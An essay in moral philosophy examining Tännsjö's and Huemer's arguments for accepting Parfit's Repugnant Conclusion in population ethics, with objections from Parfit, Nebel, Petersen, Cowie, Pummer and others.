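# Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer's defences of the Repugnant Conclusion, and whether they extend to the Very Repugnant Conclusion

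## What is the Repugnant Conclusion, and why do Tännsjö and Huemer think it is true?

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Should a couple have a third child if the rest of the family will be slightly worse off? Would a world with twice as many people, each a little less happy, be better or worse than ours? Ordinary thinking about benevolence works when the same people will exist whatever anyone does, but it soon fails when our choices affect who exists or how many people do.

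Population ethicists usually assign each life a welfare level, a number for how good the life is for the person who lives it. A life above zero is worth living, a life at zero is neutral, and a life below zero is worse than nothing. A life barely worth living is just above zero, with slightly more good than bad in it. The simplest way to rank populations is to add up the welfare levels of the people in them. The total view holds that one population is better than another if and only if it contains more total welfare.

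Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) did much to establish the field, came to this way of counting through a puzzle about identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* describes the puzzle. If a woman conceives now, while she is ill, her child will have a permanent disability. If she waits a few months, she will have a different, healthy child. Waiting seems clearly better, yet it is not better for the first child, who would then never exist. Parfit thought the change of identity should make no difference, and an easy way to respect that is to count whatever makes life worth living, regardless of whose life it is in.

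Total wellbeing grows when lives worth living are added, as well as when existing lives improve. So for any population of at least ten billion people, all very well off, the total view implies that some far larger population would be better, other things being equal, "even though its members have lives that are barely worth living". Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion and found it very hard to accept. According to Venkatesh's *Repugnance and Perfection*, most people share his reaction. The smaller population is conventionally called world A, and the larger one world Z.

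Torbjörn Tännsjö (2002), in *Why We Ought to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, and Michael Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, both argue that the conclusion is true. Tännsjö is a hedonistic utilitarian who thinks that happiness is what makes a life go well and that we ought to bring about as much of it as we can. Huemer is an ethical intuitionist who thinks moral intuitions give us some justification for moral beliefs, so it is interesting that he defends a claim so many people find counterintuitive. The Very Repugnant Conclusion is a harsher version of the thesis, in which world Z also contains any chosen number of people with terrible lives.

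### The benign addition argument

Huemer's main argument needs only three worlds.

| World | Who lives there | Total welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | the same 1 million at 101, plus 99 million others at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | the same 100 million people as in A+, all at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

Huemer calls the change from A to A+ a benign addition because everyone who already exists gains a point of welfare and the newcomers have lives worth living. His Benign Addition Principle holds that any such change is an improvement. The change from A+ to Z makes everyone equally well off and raises both total and average welfare. It counts as an improvement under a second principle, Non-anti-egalitarianism, which holds that if two populations are the same size, the one with higher total welfare, higher average welfare and a more equal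 distribution is better. Z is therefore better than A+, and A+ is better than A, so by transitivity Z is better than A. These comparisons concern only welfare and set aside justice, knowledge and other values.

The argument depends little on the particular figures. Huemer notes that an A+ can connect A and Z whenever Z has even slightly more total welfare than A, and he takes this to support the total view as well as the Repugnant Conclusion.

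Huemer derives the first premise from what he calls the Modal Pareto Principle, which says that if every being who would exist in either of two worlds would, out of rational self-interest, prefer the first, then the first is better. The original million prefer A+ because they get 101 there and 100 in A. The other 99 million prefer it because they would rather live at level 1 than not live. One might object that people who never exist cannot be worse off for it. Huemer replies that even if we ignore the 99 million, A+ is still better because it is better for the original million. This is why he uses benign addition rather than the "mere addition" of Parfit's original paradox, in which the first group is exactly as well off as before.

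Huemer says the second premise could be false only if making people more equal could itself make the world worse, and almost nobody believes that. Parfit later found another way for it to be false. Huemer gives two arguments for transitivity. The first is that someone who prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to P will pay a little for each swap and end up with what they started with, but less money. The second supposes that there are four unrelated goods, with P better than Q, Q better than R, R better than S, and S better than P. P and R together are better than Q and S together, because P is better than Q and R is better than S. But Q and S together are also better than P and R together, because Q is better than R and S is better than P. Each pair would then be better than the other, which is absurd.

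Tännsjö's version, restated in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020), makes the same kinds of changes in much smaller steps. It starts with world A, makes its people better off, and adds a large group whose lives are worth living but less happy. It then levels out the two groups, so that the better off lose less than the worse off gain, and at the same time adds as many new people as there already are, at a lower level. The process then repeats. In an example with invented numbers, a million people at welfare level 100 rise to 101 and are joined by a million at 97. The next round has two million at 99.5 with two million newcomers at 95, the one after has four million at 97.5 plus newcomers, and so on. About fifty rounds would bring everyone down to level 3 or so, with a population in the hundreds of billions of billions.

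An egalitarian may object that every round creates a new inequality. Tännsjö answers that the newcomers have no complaint, because they would not otherwise have existed and are glad to exist. His version has the advantage that nobody's welfare falls far in any single step. In Huemer's second comparison, a million people drop from 101 to 3 in one step. A reader who finds it hard to see that as an improvement will have less to object to in a fall from 99.5 to 97.5.

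### Two shorter routes

Huemer's Equivalence Argument reaches the same conclusion in a different way. Sue spends five minutes at welfare level 20 because she is enjoying an Enya video and a cucumber sandwich at once, each worth 10. Having them one after the other would be no worse, so ten minutes at level 10 is at least as good as five minutes at level 20. If Mary has the sandwich instead, her enjoyment matters as much as Sue's from an impartial standpoint. Huemer thinks this holds even if Sue ceases to exist after five minutes and Mary exists only for the next five, since each half contains an equal benefit and the value of the whole is the sum of the values of its halves. If the two instead live at the same time, the outcome is still at least as good, so two people at level 10 for five minutes are at least as good as one person at level 20 for five minutes. Doubling the population while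 halving average welfare therefore makes the outcome no worse, and repeating this step leads to Z.

The argument depends mainly on two of these steps. Swapping Mary for Sue is harmless only if the value of a life is the sum of the value of its moments, and many people think a new life does not make up for what is lost when another is cut short. The argument also assumes that two modest pleasures can add up to level 20. If someone is at level 20 because of a long marriage, it is much less clear that the 20 divides into two 10s.

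Huemer also argues that worthwhile lives are good, and that more of a good thing is better. Money is worth less at the margin the more one has because another $100 brings a millionaire little extra welfare, but welfare cannot yield less of itself. Huemer adds that if anthropologists discovered that humanity was older than we had thought, and that more people had already lived, we would not have less reason to avoid a nuclear war. So the value of later lives does not seem to shrink as the number of earlier ones grows, and there is no evident reason why distance in space should matter if distance in time does not. If the value of additional lives never diminishes, enough slightly good lives will together exceed any given amount of value. Most of this argument restates the total view, but the nuclear war case provides some independent support.

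### Ways to resist

Ranking populations by average welfare instead of total avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, since Z averages 3 and A averages 100. But it leads to what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named the Sadistic Conclusion, that it would sometimes be better to add people whose lives are worse than nothing than to add a larger number whose lives are worth living. If a million people are at level 100, adding a million more at level 1 lowers the average to 50.5, while adding one miserable person at −10 hardly changes it, so on the average view it is better to add the miserable person. Huemer shows that a theory implies the Sadistic Conclusion if it gives the average any independent weight.

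Critical-level theories still add up welfare, but each person contributes their welfare minus some positive level, say 10. Everyone in Z then counts for −7, and Z as a whole for −700 million. This blocks the first step of the benign addition argument, because A+ scores −800 million against 90 million for A. But everyone in A+ would prefer it to A. Worse, a million people in torment at −100 come to only −110 million, so a world of nothing but torment would be better than Z. Huemer calls this the Strong Sadistic Conclusion, and it is much harder to believe than the Repugnant Conclusion. A milder theory gives lives between 0 and 10 no value either way. Parfit (2016), who largely agrees with Huemer about critical levels, points out in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* that it would then be no worse if people whose lives could have been almost reasonably good had lives barely worth living.

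In *Mere Addition and the Separateness of Persons*, Rendall (2012) objects to the addition step for another reason, which is that the addition is bad because of what it would lead to. If a population is only just above the threshold for a good life, adding worse-off people would create an inequality that makes it right to share things out, and sharing would leave everyone below the threshold. Rendall has in mind additions that leave the original people as they were. In Huemer's version the original people gain too, so Rendall would have to say that a world is worse even though everyone in it prefers it.

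Person-affecting views start from the idea that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, which Jan Narveson defended in the 1960s. If people who do not exist in A have no welfare there to compare, Z is worse than A for the original million and better for nobody, so A is better. Huemer replies with a case in which present people gain slightly and ten billion new people come to exist in constant agony. On Narveson's view, this change is an improvement because it harms nobody who would otherwise have existed. The view also ranks the outcomes in a circle. A+ is better than A because it is better for everyone in A. Z is better than A+ because a million people lose 98 points each and 99 million gain 2 each, a net gain of 100 million points among people who exist in both. Yet the view also ranks A above Z.

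Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin accept such circles and give up transitivity. Rachels starts from the intuition that no amount of mild pleasure is as good as fifty years of ecstasy, even though a longer duration could make up for each small loss of intensity between the two. Huemer does not share this intuition and observes that it fades when the ecstasy lasts one second and the mild pleasure a thousand years. Tännsjö keeps transitivity because he holds that each state of affairs contains a definite amount of value, and that one is better than another because it contains more.

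### Does welfare lie on one scale?

Tännsjö's remark brings out an assumption behind the argument so far, that welfare is a single real number. In *Totalism without Repugnance*, Nebel (2022) argues that the total view, combined with this assumption, leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. Any positive number, however small, will exceed any larger number if added to itself enough times, which is called the Archimedean property. Suppose instead that each life has two scores, one for important goods such as knowledge, friendship and virtue, and one for trivial goods such as mild sensory pleasure, and that the trivial score counts only when the important scores are equal. This is a lexical ordering. An excellent life has a positive important score, while a life barely worth living has an important score of zero and a small positive trivial score. We can still calculate a population's total welfare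 by adding up each score separately, but no number of lives barely worth living will contain as much welfare as a population of excellent ones, so the total view no longer implies the Repugnant Conclusion.

On these terms, the benign addition argument fails at the step from A+ to Z. A+ contains a million lives with important goods and Z contains no such lives, so Z has less total welfare than A+. Non-anti-egalitarianism applies only when the total goes up, so it does not cover this comparison. A person could therefore accept all three of Huemer's premises and still deny his conclusion. Huemer writes that any theory that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion must reject Modal Pareto, Transitivity or Non-anti-egalitarianism, but this holds only given his opening stipulation that numbers can represent levels of well-being, which assumes the single scale.

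Parfit suggested in the 1980s that losing the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, might outweigh any gain in lesser goods. Huemer replies that Haydn is only slightly inferior to Mozart, someone else is only slightly inferior to Haydn, and so on down to Enya. He asks where in this sequence there could be a difference so great that no amount of the lesser music could make up for it. Tännsjö's argument from small steps raises the same problem for Nebel, since the important goods must run out at some step.

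Nebel concedes that the simple two-score ordering is too extreme, because it makes one excellent life better than any number of mediocre ones. His considered proposal adds thresholds. A large enough advantage in important goods outweighs any quantity of trivial ones, but a smaller advantage may leave two populations incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. This shrinks the gap between neighbouring lives, and he attributes the remaining apparent absurdity to vagueness about which lives count as excellent. In a footnote, however, he says that since writing the chapter he has developed serious doubts about whether incommensurability is possible.

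Risk raises a further problem for views like Nebel's. In a 2010 paper, Huemer asked what they imply about choosing between a charity that has only some probability of producing an important good and one that is certain to give many people trivial benefits. If any probability of the important good is enough to outweigh the trivial benefits, we should spend everything on long shots. If only certainty is enough, important goods never matter in practice. If there is a cut-off, two risky charities might each fall below it but together exceed it, so that we should fund both but not either one alone. Nebel answers that funding one alone is permissible but not required. This may be the best answer available, but it permits us to forgo any number of certain small benefits for a tiny chance of an important good.

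As Nebel says, hedonists who give no pleasure or pain lexical priority cannot use this escape. Tännsjö measures lives in hedons, units of happiness that can in principle be counted, so the single scale is part of his theory. Huemer addresses his argument to people with many different views about what makes a life good, and some of them have not accepted the single scale as a premise.

In his last published paper on the problem, Parfit takes a related line against an argument nearly identical to Huemer's. The argument starts with N people at welfare level 100. The first change raises them to level 200 and adds a million times as many people at level 1. The second puts everyone at level 2. Parfit accepts that the first change is an improvement. He denies that the second is, although it brings more welfare and more equality, because lives at level 2 would contain no art, no science and no deep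 loves or friendships, and he thinks that loss makes the world worse.

Parfit's reply is weaker when the steps are small. When the best-off people fall only from 101 to 99, and a million times as many rise from 95 to 99, he says that the two worlds are "imprecisely equally good", meaning that neither is better and that slightly improving one would not necessarily make it better than the other. He admits that this is not plausible in itself, but argues that it is less implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion, so the argument still fails. His reply therefore depends on how much we should trust the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion, and Tännsjö and Huemer think we should trust it very little.

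Parfit's solution also has a gap. Fanciullo notes in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion* that imprecision arises only where lives differ in quality. If the people in a world Z lived exactly as well as those in A, but for only a minute each, the two worlds would differ only in the length and number of lives. The comparisons would then be precise again, and Parfit would have to conclude that enough of these one-minute lives would be better than A. He might have been willing to accept that, since he had said that a version with very short lives was significantly less repugnant.

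### What follows in practice

Tännsjö assumes that, other things being equal, someone who can produce either of two worlds ought to produce the better one, provided they can do so without killing the innocent, breaking promises or the like. He says he would have no intuitions about population ethics at all if ranking worlds had no such link to action. In an essay for the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*, he concludes that we should go to great lengths to keep civilisation going, even if it means living for a time under an enlightened global despotism.

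Huemer is keener to reassure readers that the total view does not support aiming at a future in which each of our descendants has a single cramped room and just enough gruel. Total welfare is the number of people multiplied by their average welfare. He argues that when the population is small, extra people may benefit one another through economies of scale and the exchange of ideas, but past some point crowding and scarcity lower the average faster than new lives can make up for it. Total welfare therefore peaks while average welfare is still well above zero, and a world of gruel lies far past that peak. He grants that his curves are right only in their general shape and that making them precise would take empirical research. His reassurance also depends on slightly good lives taking many resources to sustain. If they ever took very few, the peak would move towards Z, and on the total view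 we should then move towards Z too.

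## Is Tännsjö right that lives barely worth living are much like our own?

People who find no fault in the benign addition argument may still feel sure that A is better than Z. Tännsjö cannot simply ignore that feeling, because he thinks moral intuitions are our evidence for and against moral theories. But he also thinks we should find out where an intuition comes from before we rely on it, which he calls cognitive psychotherapy. Some intuitions disappear once we know their source. Others persist, as a stick in water still looks bent to someone who has studied optics, but we stop treating them as evidence. A debunking argument is an argument that an intuition fails this kind of test. In his, Huemer attributes the intuition that A is better to several biases, while Tännsjö mostly thinks we picture the two worlds wrongly.

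### Which world would you rather live in?

Tännsjö warns that when we compare A with Z, we may slip into asking which we would like to live in. The answer is obviously A, but that assumes we would exist there, and A has very few people. If self-interest matters here at all, he says, we should compare a more or less certain life in Z with a small chance of a life in A and a large chance of never existing.

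Suppose, using Huemer's figures, that you are one of 100 million possible people. All of them exist in Z, at welfare level 3. Only a million exist in A, at level 100, so you have a 1 in 100 chance of being among them. If never existing counts as zero, your expected welfare is 1 from A and 3 from Z. On these odds, the world with more total welfare is always the better gamble, because your expected welfare is the total divided by the number of possible people. But if you were certain to exist in either world, you would expect 100 from A and 3 from Z, and the world with the higher average would be the better gamble.

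So the choice of probabilities determines the answer in advance. In a note to his 2002 article, Tännsjö reports that Ragnar Francén and Niklas Juth objected that his probabilities were arbitrary. He replies that they seem to him to reflect our intuitions about justice as fairness, and that even if they do not, "In which world would I like to live?" is still the wrong question. He is right about that, but if the gamble only reminds us not to ask the wrong question, it gives us no reason to prefer Z and does not change the intuition of someone who never asked it.

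In *Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Tännsjö (1998) had already imagined people choosing a world without knowing whether they would exist in it. He claimed that they should choose the larger population even if they followed maximin, the rule of making the worst possible outcome as good as possible. But maximin ignores probabilities, so if some possible people miss out on existence in both worlds, the worst outcome is the same in both and maximin doesn't favour either. Parfit had objected that we can imagine a history in which we never existed, but cannot suppose that we might turn out never to exist in the actual history. Tännsjö finds this no harder to suppose than not knowing one's own sex. But he describes the person who misses out as someone who "all of a sudden" perishes, which sounds like dying and so makes the small population look worse than it should.

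### Are ordinary lives only just worth living?

Tännsjö's bolder claim is that people in Z would be no worse off than affluent people are now. In the 1998 book he says that most people whose basic needs are met can have lives worth living, but that their lives rarely get much better than that, however lucky they are and however many gadgets they own. Things like requited love, successful creative work and the right drugs do bring bliss, but only briefly. By 2020 he was suggesting that an ordinary life, with its ups and downs, might come to +1 hedon in total.

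He credits John Mackie with making this suggestion first, and names Jesper Ryberg as another ally. Ryberg (1996) argued that the Repugnant Conclusion may be acceptable after all. He later wrote that the happy experiences in a normal privileged life do not vastly outweigh the unhappy ones, though he called this judgement "highly impressionistic", as Cowie (2016) notes in *Does the repugnant conclusion have any probative force?*

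Petersen, in *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion*, finds two arguments in Tännsjö. The first is that lives in Z are no different from privileged lives today, so the conclusion is not repugnant. The second is that if we already live like the people in Z, we cannot imagine life in A, so we cannot compare the two worlds and have no grounds to object when a theory ranks Z higher. Both arguments assume that our own lives are barely worth living.

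Holtug replied that his life could be significantly worse and still be worth living. Petersen gives the example of a privileged man who loses an arm in an accident and has to give up golf and tennis. He takes up chess and darts, but they don't nearly make up for the loss. His life still seems worth living, which would hardly be possible if it had been only just worth living before. Tännsjö answered such cases by citing members of the Disabled People's Organisation, who always told him that they had thought everything was over when the accident happened, but that once they adapted, their lives were different but no worse.

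Petersen accepts that many people adapt like this, but doubts that everyone does. He once spent a year teaching philosophy to mentally ill people at a day centre. Everyone he talked to there said that life had become significantly worse since the illness began, but that therapy and medication made it worth living. Tännsjö might say that they were mistaken, since people can want to go on living for reasons that have little to do with how happy they are. Their testimony still counts against him. The reports of adaptation don't support his view, because someone at +50 could return to their old level of happiness after an accident just as fully as someone at +1, so the return doesn't show how high that level was.

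Perhaps Tännsjö does not need our lives to be only just worth living. If we are at +5 and people in A are at +100, we are much closer to Z than to A, even though we could lose most of our happiness and still be above zero. But he would then have to admit that people in Z are noticeably worse off than we are.

The claim that privileged lives are barely worth living also implies that few worse lives are worth living. The short Swedish piece *Varför Tännsjö bör bli vegetarian* ("Why Tännsjö should become a vegetarian") applies this to farm animals. Tännsjö told the magazine *Fokus* in 2008 that eating meat is not wrong, and that few lives, human or animal, are so bad that it would have been better if they had never existed. But if human lives are barely worth living and farm animals are much worse off than humans, farm animals must have lives that are not worth living. Tännsjö could deny that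 farm animals are less happy than we are, but the same difficulty arises for people who are much poorer or sicker than he is. In the 2004 reprint of his article, he accepts that many people probably have lives that are not worth living, which is hard to reconcile with what he told *Fokus*.

### Good on the whole, or good each day?

Petersen distinguishes two interpretations of a life barely worth living. On the global interpretation, the good slightly outweighs the bad over the whole life. On the local one, each day is slightly good, so a life of eighty years, or more than 29,000 days, might have a great deal of good in it overall. In the 1990s Tännsjö sometimes seemed to have the local interpretation in mind, since he said that his pessimism was compatible with a long life containing a good deal of value, but the +1 in his 2020 paper is plainly global.

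Tännsjö's claim about ordinary lives is easier to believe on the local interpretation, but the Repugnant Conclusion is about whole lives. On the global interpretation, a life barely worth living could be neutral throughout except for one pleasant moment. Petersen calls this a "beep-life". Nobody thinks that privileged people live like that, so Tännsjö's comparison covers only some lives that are barely worth living.

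Venkatesh describes several others. A roller-coaster life has all the joys of an excellent life and almost enough suffering to outweigh them. A Cinderella life is miserable at first and then happy. Someone with chronic pain might have the same friendships, art and achievements as a person in A but enjoy them all much less. These lives are recognisably human, and they seem better than the phrase "barely worth living" suggests. Venkatesh adds that we probably misjudge drab lives, which have no pain and no pleasures except potatoes and muzak. Such a life would bore an ordinary person, so when we try to imagine it we may imagine a bad life instead. This point helps Tännsjö more than his own remarks about gadgets and drugs do, because it explains how we might misjudge Z without assuming that our own lives are barely worth living.

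### The comparison with A

Holtug and Arrhenius object that this is irrelevant, because people find it repugnant to rank Z above A, however Z compares with our world. Arrhenius asks us to grant that everyone alive today has a life barely worth living, and to choose between two futures. In one, the population grows enormously and welfare stays at its present level. In the other, the population stays the same size and everyone becomes very happy. He thinks the second future is obviously better.

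Arrhenius's example is good, but it isn't quite a pure comparison of A with Z, because the happy future benefits people who already exist, and we might favour it for their sake. We can remove this complication by supposing both futures begin after everyone now alive has died. The smaller, happier future still seems better, though a little less obviously.

Petersen does not find Arrhenius's answer obvious. He imagines that you can either give your seventy-year-old father a drug that will make him very happy until he is 120, or have a child whose life will be as good as yours and your father's are now. It is not clear to him that you should choose the drug. But if ordinary lives are barely worth living, the total view favours the drug, since fifty very happy years contain far more welfare than one ordinary life. Anyone who would rather have the child must be moved by something other than total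 welfare, such as a dislike of drugged happiness or a wish to be a parent. The example therefore does not support ranking Z above A.

The argument that we cannot imagine life in A is weaker still. Arrhenius finds it incredible that very good lives could be logically impossible, and Petersen agrees that we can test a moral principle against a case we cannot imagine in detail. Tännsjö later suggests that we can easily imagine such lives by making them very long. If eighty years of ordinary life are worth +1, then 8,000 years are worth +100. He asks whether A is still obviously better if its people live much as we do but for many centuries, while in Z one generation follows another. A is not obviously better in this case, but this may be because most of us think of an excellent life as one that is better while it lasts. We can learn little from the example about a world A whose people are much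 happier than we are at every moment.

### Do we know what these lives are like?

Cowie thinks both sides claim to know too much. He discusses a test that Clark Wolf and Partha Dasgupta use to find the point at which a life becomes worth living. They ask us to imagine someone who is going to have a child and to consider only how well the child's life will go. If that gives no reason against having the child, the life is worth living. Dasgupta thinks the test puts that point above an income of one or two dollars a day, and possibly a lot higher. Wolf says that once he imagines everyone in Z to be as well off as the test requires, he can hardly find the conclusion repugnant.

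Cowie applies the same test to a child who will live on less than three dollars a day, with little schooling, few political liberties and a low life expectancy. He thinks one could reasonably judge that creating this child, whose life will be like billions of others, is fine. So the test allows such a wide range of answers that the Repugnant Conclusion looks acceptable at one end and repugnant at the other. Measuring happiness directly is no easier, because we would need a way to weigh the length of experiences against their intensity, records of how people feel over whole lifetimes, and a method for adding it all up. Without these, Cowie says, neither Ryberg nor Holtug can know whether privileged lives are close to the line, as Ryberg claims, or well above it, as Holtug does. He concludes that the Repugnant Conclusion has little force as evidence for or against the total view. Tännsjö sometimes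 says much the same, as in a 2015 book where he claims only that there is no evidence either way.

Holtug and Arrhenius could reply that it is wrong to give up so much quality for quantity, whatever life in Z is like. Cowie answers by imagining a world with far fewer people than A, whose lives are as much better than lives in A as lives in A are than lives in Z. Preferring A to this world would involve the same kind of trade, and he does not find it repugnant. He infers that our reaction to Z depends on how badly off we think its people are. This is plausible, but he may also be unmoved because he has no idea what a life so much better than an already excellent one would be like.

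A more direct reply to Cowie is that even if he is right that we do not know how close ordinary lives are to the line, we can still describe some lives just above it. Petersen's beep-life is one, if we grant that a neutral life with one pleasant moment is possible. We can then ask whether enough of these lives would be better than ten billion excellent ones, and most people will say no. Cowie's argument better supports the claim that nobody should rely much on comparing Z with life in Sweden.

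### Ten billion whales

In his 2020 paper Tännsjö adds what he calls the principle of unrestricted instantiation. On this principle, we should rely on the abstract intuition that Z is worse than A only if the intuition holds for every concrete version of the two worlds. If it holds only when we fill in the details in a certain way, then we are reacting to those details and should examine them separately.

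Tännsjö's main example is a world A of ten billion blue whales. Each lives for eighty years, feeds on krill, never goes hungry or worries, never falls into dreamless sleep, and accumulates about +1,000 hedons. World Z contains people like us, who spend a third of their lives asleep, a third in anxiety, grief or unrequited love, and a third quite happy, and who accumulate +1 each. He doubts that anyone will still feel sure that A is better. He mentions only "billions and billions" of people, but the whales have ten trillion hedons between them, so Z needs more than ten trillion people to have a higher total, over a thousand times as many as are alive today.

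To the suspicion that we favour the people out of prejudice against animals, Tännsjö replies that many of us feel strong sympathy for whales. But we can sympathise with whales and still think that human lives matter more, or that a world with music and friendship has something that a world of contented feeding lacks. If so, we accept this Z because of a special feature of the example, just as, according to Tännsjö, others reject Z because they picture it without Mozart. The same objection applies to his suggestion that we think of A as ten billion people who use up the Earth's resources and bring sentient life to a happy end, and of Z as life continuing modestly for millions of years. We may prefer Z there because we do not want life to end.

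A fairer test would put the higher goods in both worlds. Tännsjö describes a version in which people in Z work so hard for these goods that they end up at +1, while people in A get them without effort. Parfit, who thought that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing the best ones, considered a similar Z, in which each person has one of the best experiences once. He found it less repugnant than the drab version, but still found it hard to believe that it would be better than A. Tännsjö thinks Parfit should have admitted that this Z is not repugnant at all, but Parfit reported that the loss of the best things explains only part of his reaction.

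The argument also faces a logical difficulty, which Tännsjö acknowledges. The Repugnant Conclusion is false if there is even one world A that no Z could improve on. An objector can therefore concede the whale example and insist that no Z could be better than a world of ten billion flourishing human beings. Tännsjö replies that the repugnance is supposed to lie in the general claim that an A could never be worse than a Z. The whale example may well refute this general claim, but an objector can reject the Repugnant Conclusion without relying on it.

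Venkatesh distinguishes the claim that, for any A, some kind of Z would be better from the stronger claim that every kind of Z would be better if it were large enough. This partly helps Tännsjö, because Parfit originally stated only the weaker claim, and objecting only to drab lives doesn't show that it is false. But the total view implies the stronger claim too, since it ranks populations only by their total wellbeing. Venkatesh points out that the benign addition argument also leads to the stronger claim, because its premises don't restrict the kind of barely good lives we end up with. Anyone who accepts that argument must accept that enough drab lives, or enough beep-lives, would be better than A.

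Tännsjö suggests that people who mind the loss of art and friendship can give higher pleasures extra weight and still hold a total view, though one of a different kind. He says something similar about terrible suffering, but he doubts that either adjustment is justified. Without them, he has to defend the version of Z in which lives are drab as well as the versions in which they resemble our own.

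## Can intuitions about huge populations be trusted?

Tännsjö's comparison with ordinary lives does little to make the drab version of Z more attractive, and most people still feel sure that A is better. Huemer thinks they should give up this intuition anyway. He accepts that it can be reasonable to reject an argument without knowing what is wrong with it. Nobody has to solve Zeno's paradox before believing that things move. But intuitions are sometimes mistaken, so he proposes five questions for deciding whether to revise one:

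1. Does it conflict with other firm and widely shared intuitions?
2. Is there a plausible error theory, an account of the biases or mistakes that might produce it?
3. Are there several independent arguments against it?
4. Is it a bare intuition, with little support from other intuitions and no satisfactory theory to explain it?
5. Does the opposite view have a natural theoretical explanation?

Each yes is a reason to revise the intuition. Huemer thinks reasonable people may disagree about which intuition to give up when intuitions merely conflict, but that only a dogmatist would keep one if all five answers are yes. He answers yes to all five for the intuition that A is better than Z. That intuition conflicts with the premises of the benign addition argument taken together, and he has three further arguments against it. The theories that would support it have worse consequences of their own.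 And if the value of lives adds up, it is easy to see why Z would be better.

Some of these answers are weaker than Huemer suggests. His Equivalence Argument and his argument that more of a good thing is better both assume that value adds up, across moments or across lives. He would naturally explain why Z is better in the same way, so he counts one assumption several times. Nebel's theory of important and trivial goods has since given the preference for A some of the theoretical support that Huemer found lacking. His case therefore depends a good deal on the error theory.

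### Three ways to misjudge Z

Besides the mistake of asking which world we would prefer to live in, Huemer describes three things that may distort our judgement. The best known is that we cannot picture large numbers. Broome (2004) had already argued in *Weighing Lives* that even the best philosophers have no intuitive grasp of tens of billions of people, and should not expect their intuitions about such numbers to be true. He thinks we need a moral theory instead, and must develop it with great care because its mistakes won't show themselves as clearly as those of a badly designed bridge, which falls down.

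Huemer illustrates the point with a joke. An astronomer says in a lecture that the sun will burn out in five billion years. A listener who mishears this as five million panics, then relaxes on hearing the correct figure. Huemer argues that once a population passes a fairly low number, our feelings about it depend heavily on how well off its people are and only weakly on how many there are. Z's only advantage over A is its size, so our intuitions favour A.

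We also underestimate how much many small quantities add up to. Huemer cites a 1978 study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein in which people said they were more willing to wear seat belts when told the lifetime risk of injury than when told the risk per trip. He then asks how thick a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be after fifty folds. He says most people will guess less than a hundred feet, but the answer is about 18 million miles.

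But people correct this kind of error as soon as someone does the sum. Once they have worked out the thickness of the paper, nobody insists that it is under a hundred feet. People still think A is better even when they know that Z contains three times as much welfare, so their mistake, if they are making one, cannot just be bad arithmetic.

Huemer has another example that does not depend on arithmetic. Many people think that one death is worse than any number of mild headaches. If so, it is presumably worse than any amount of inconvenience, and we should drastically lower the speed limit. We should also make every other change that would save a life by making life less convenient or entertaining, until nearly all of life's pleasures had gone. One answer is that by then each person would have lost far more than the equivalent of a headache. The philosopher Johann Frick has developed another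 answer, which comes up in an interview on the podcast 80,000 Hours. It is that nobody knows in advance whom a policy such as a higher speed limit will kill. Each person gets a small benefit in return for a tiny risk, which is different from letting an identified person die so that others can avoid headaches.

The remaining distortion concerns quality of life. To judge that a realistic life is near zero, we have to weigh many kinds of good and bad, and Huemer thinks we could easily mistake a life at −1 for one at 2, or the reverse. In his example everyone in Z is at 3, so an error of three points per life would wipe out Z's entire welfare total of 300 million. Imagining a simpler life does not help much, because boredom misleads us, as it does with Venkatesh's drab lives. This may be the most persuasive part of Huemer's error theory, and it doesn't depend on large numbers.

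### Jon and Mary's third child

Huemer also argues that we favour people who already exist over people who might. Jon and Mary have two children and are thinking of having a third, who would have a life well worth living but would leave the parents slightly worse off. A friend tells them it would be better not to, and most of us would find this advice perfectly reasonable. They have the child anyway and call her Sally. Twenty years later, when everything has turned out as expected, the friend says at dinner with the whole family that it would have been better if Sally had never been born.

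This now seems both unreasonable and offensive. Yet the friend has only repeated the original claim in the past tense, and its truth can't depend on when someone says it. Huemer considers whether the friend first meant only that a third child would be worse for Jon and Mary. But many of us would have accepted the same advice even if the couple had asked what would be best overall, counting the child. He concludes that we were wrong the first time, because we find it hard to sympathise with someone who does not exist yet. If Sally's birth was good even though it left her parents worse off, new lives can make up for losses to existing people, and a series of such changes might lead from a world like A to a world like Z.

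The case suggests that one of our reactions is mistaken, but it is less clear which. Sally's presence at the table may distort our judgement as much as her absence did. If her life were only just worth living and her parents had lost more than she gained, the friend's remark would be true on the total view, but it would be just as offensive. A bias towards existing people could also explain why we resist adding people to a world that already has some, but it does not explain why we prefer A to Z when both are imaginary.

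### Do we have to imagine the numbers?

Parfit agrees that people underestimate what natural selection can achieve over millions of years, but denies that a similar failure explains why we find the Repugnant Conclusion hard to accept. He says that even if we cannot imagine very large numbers, we can understand the belief that no number of lives barely worth living would be better than many very good ones. That is true, but we can also understand, and feel sure of, the false belief that no number of years would be enough for natural selection to produce an eye. Parfit needs some reason to think that the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion would survive if we could grasp the numbers.

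Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, tries to supply one. He calls people who distrust such intuitions "large number sceptics", and counts Tännsjö, Broome and Huemer among them. His main example compares two years of excruciating torture for one person with very mild hangnail pains, each lasting a minute and felt by a different person. Many people think that no number of hangnails would be worse than the torture. Pummer grants that nobody can imagine billions of years of hangnails, and asks what we would think if we could.

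Pummer starts with amounts we can imagine. A year of hangnail pain is about 525,000 minutes of it, and we can picture several people each having a year of it. Two years of torture seems worse than four years of hangnail pain, and also worse than 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 years. Many of us do not become less confident as the number goes up. Pummer argues that if there were some number at which we would change our minds, our confidence should drop as we get closer to it. So we have reason to think that we would keep the intuition however much hangnail pain we could imagine, and this gives us some reason to believe it.

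Pummer considers an opponent who starts with a small case and scales it up. Ten thousand hangnails, about a week's worth, may seem worse than one second of torture. If so, 20,000 should be worse than two seconds, and so on up to two years. Pummer answers that many people no longer find the hangnails worse once the torture lasts minutes or hours.

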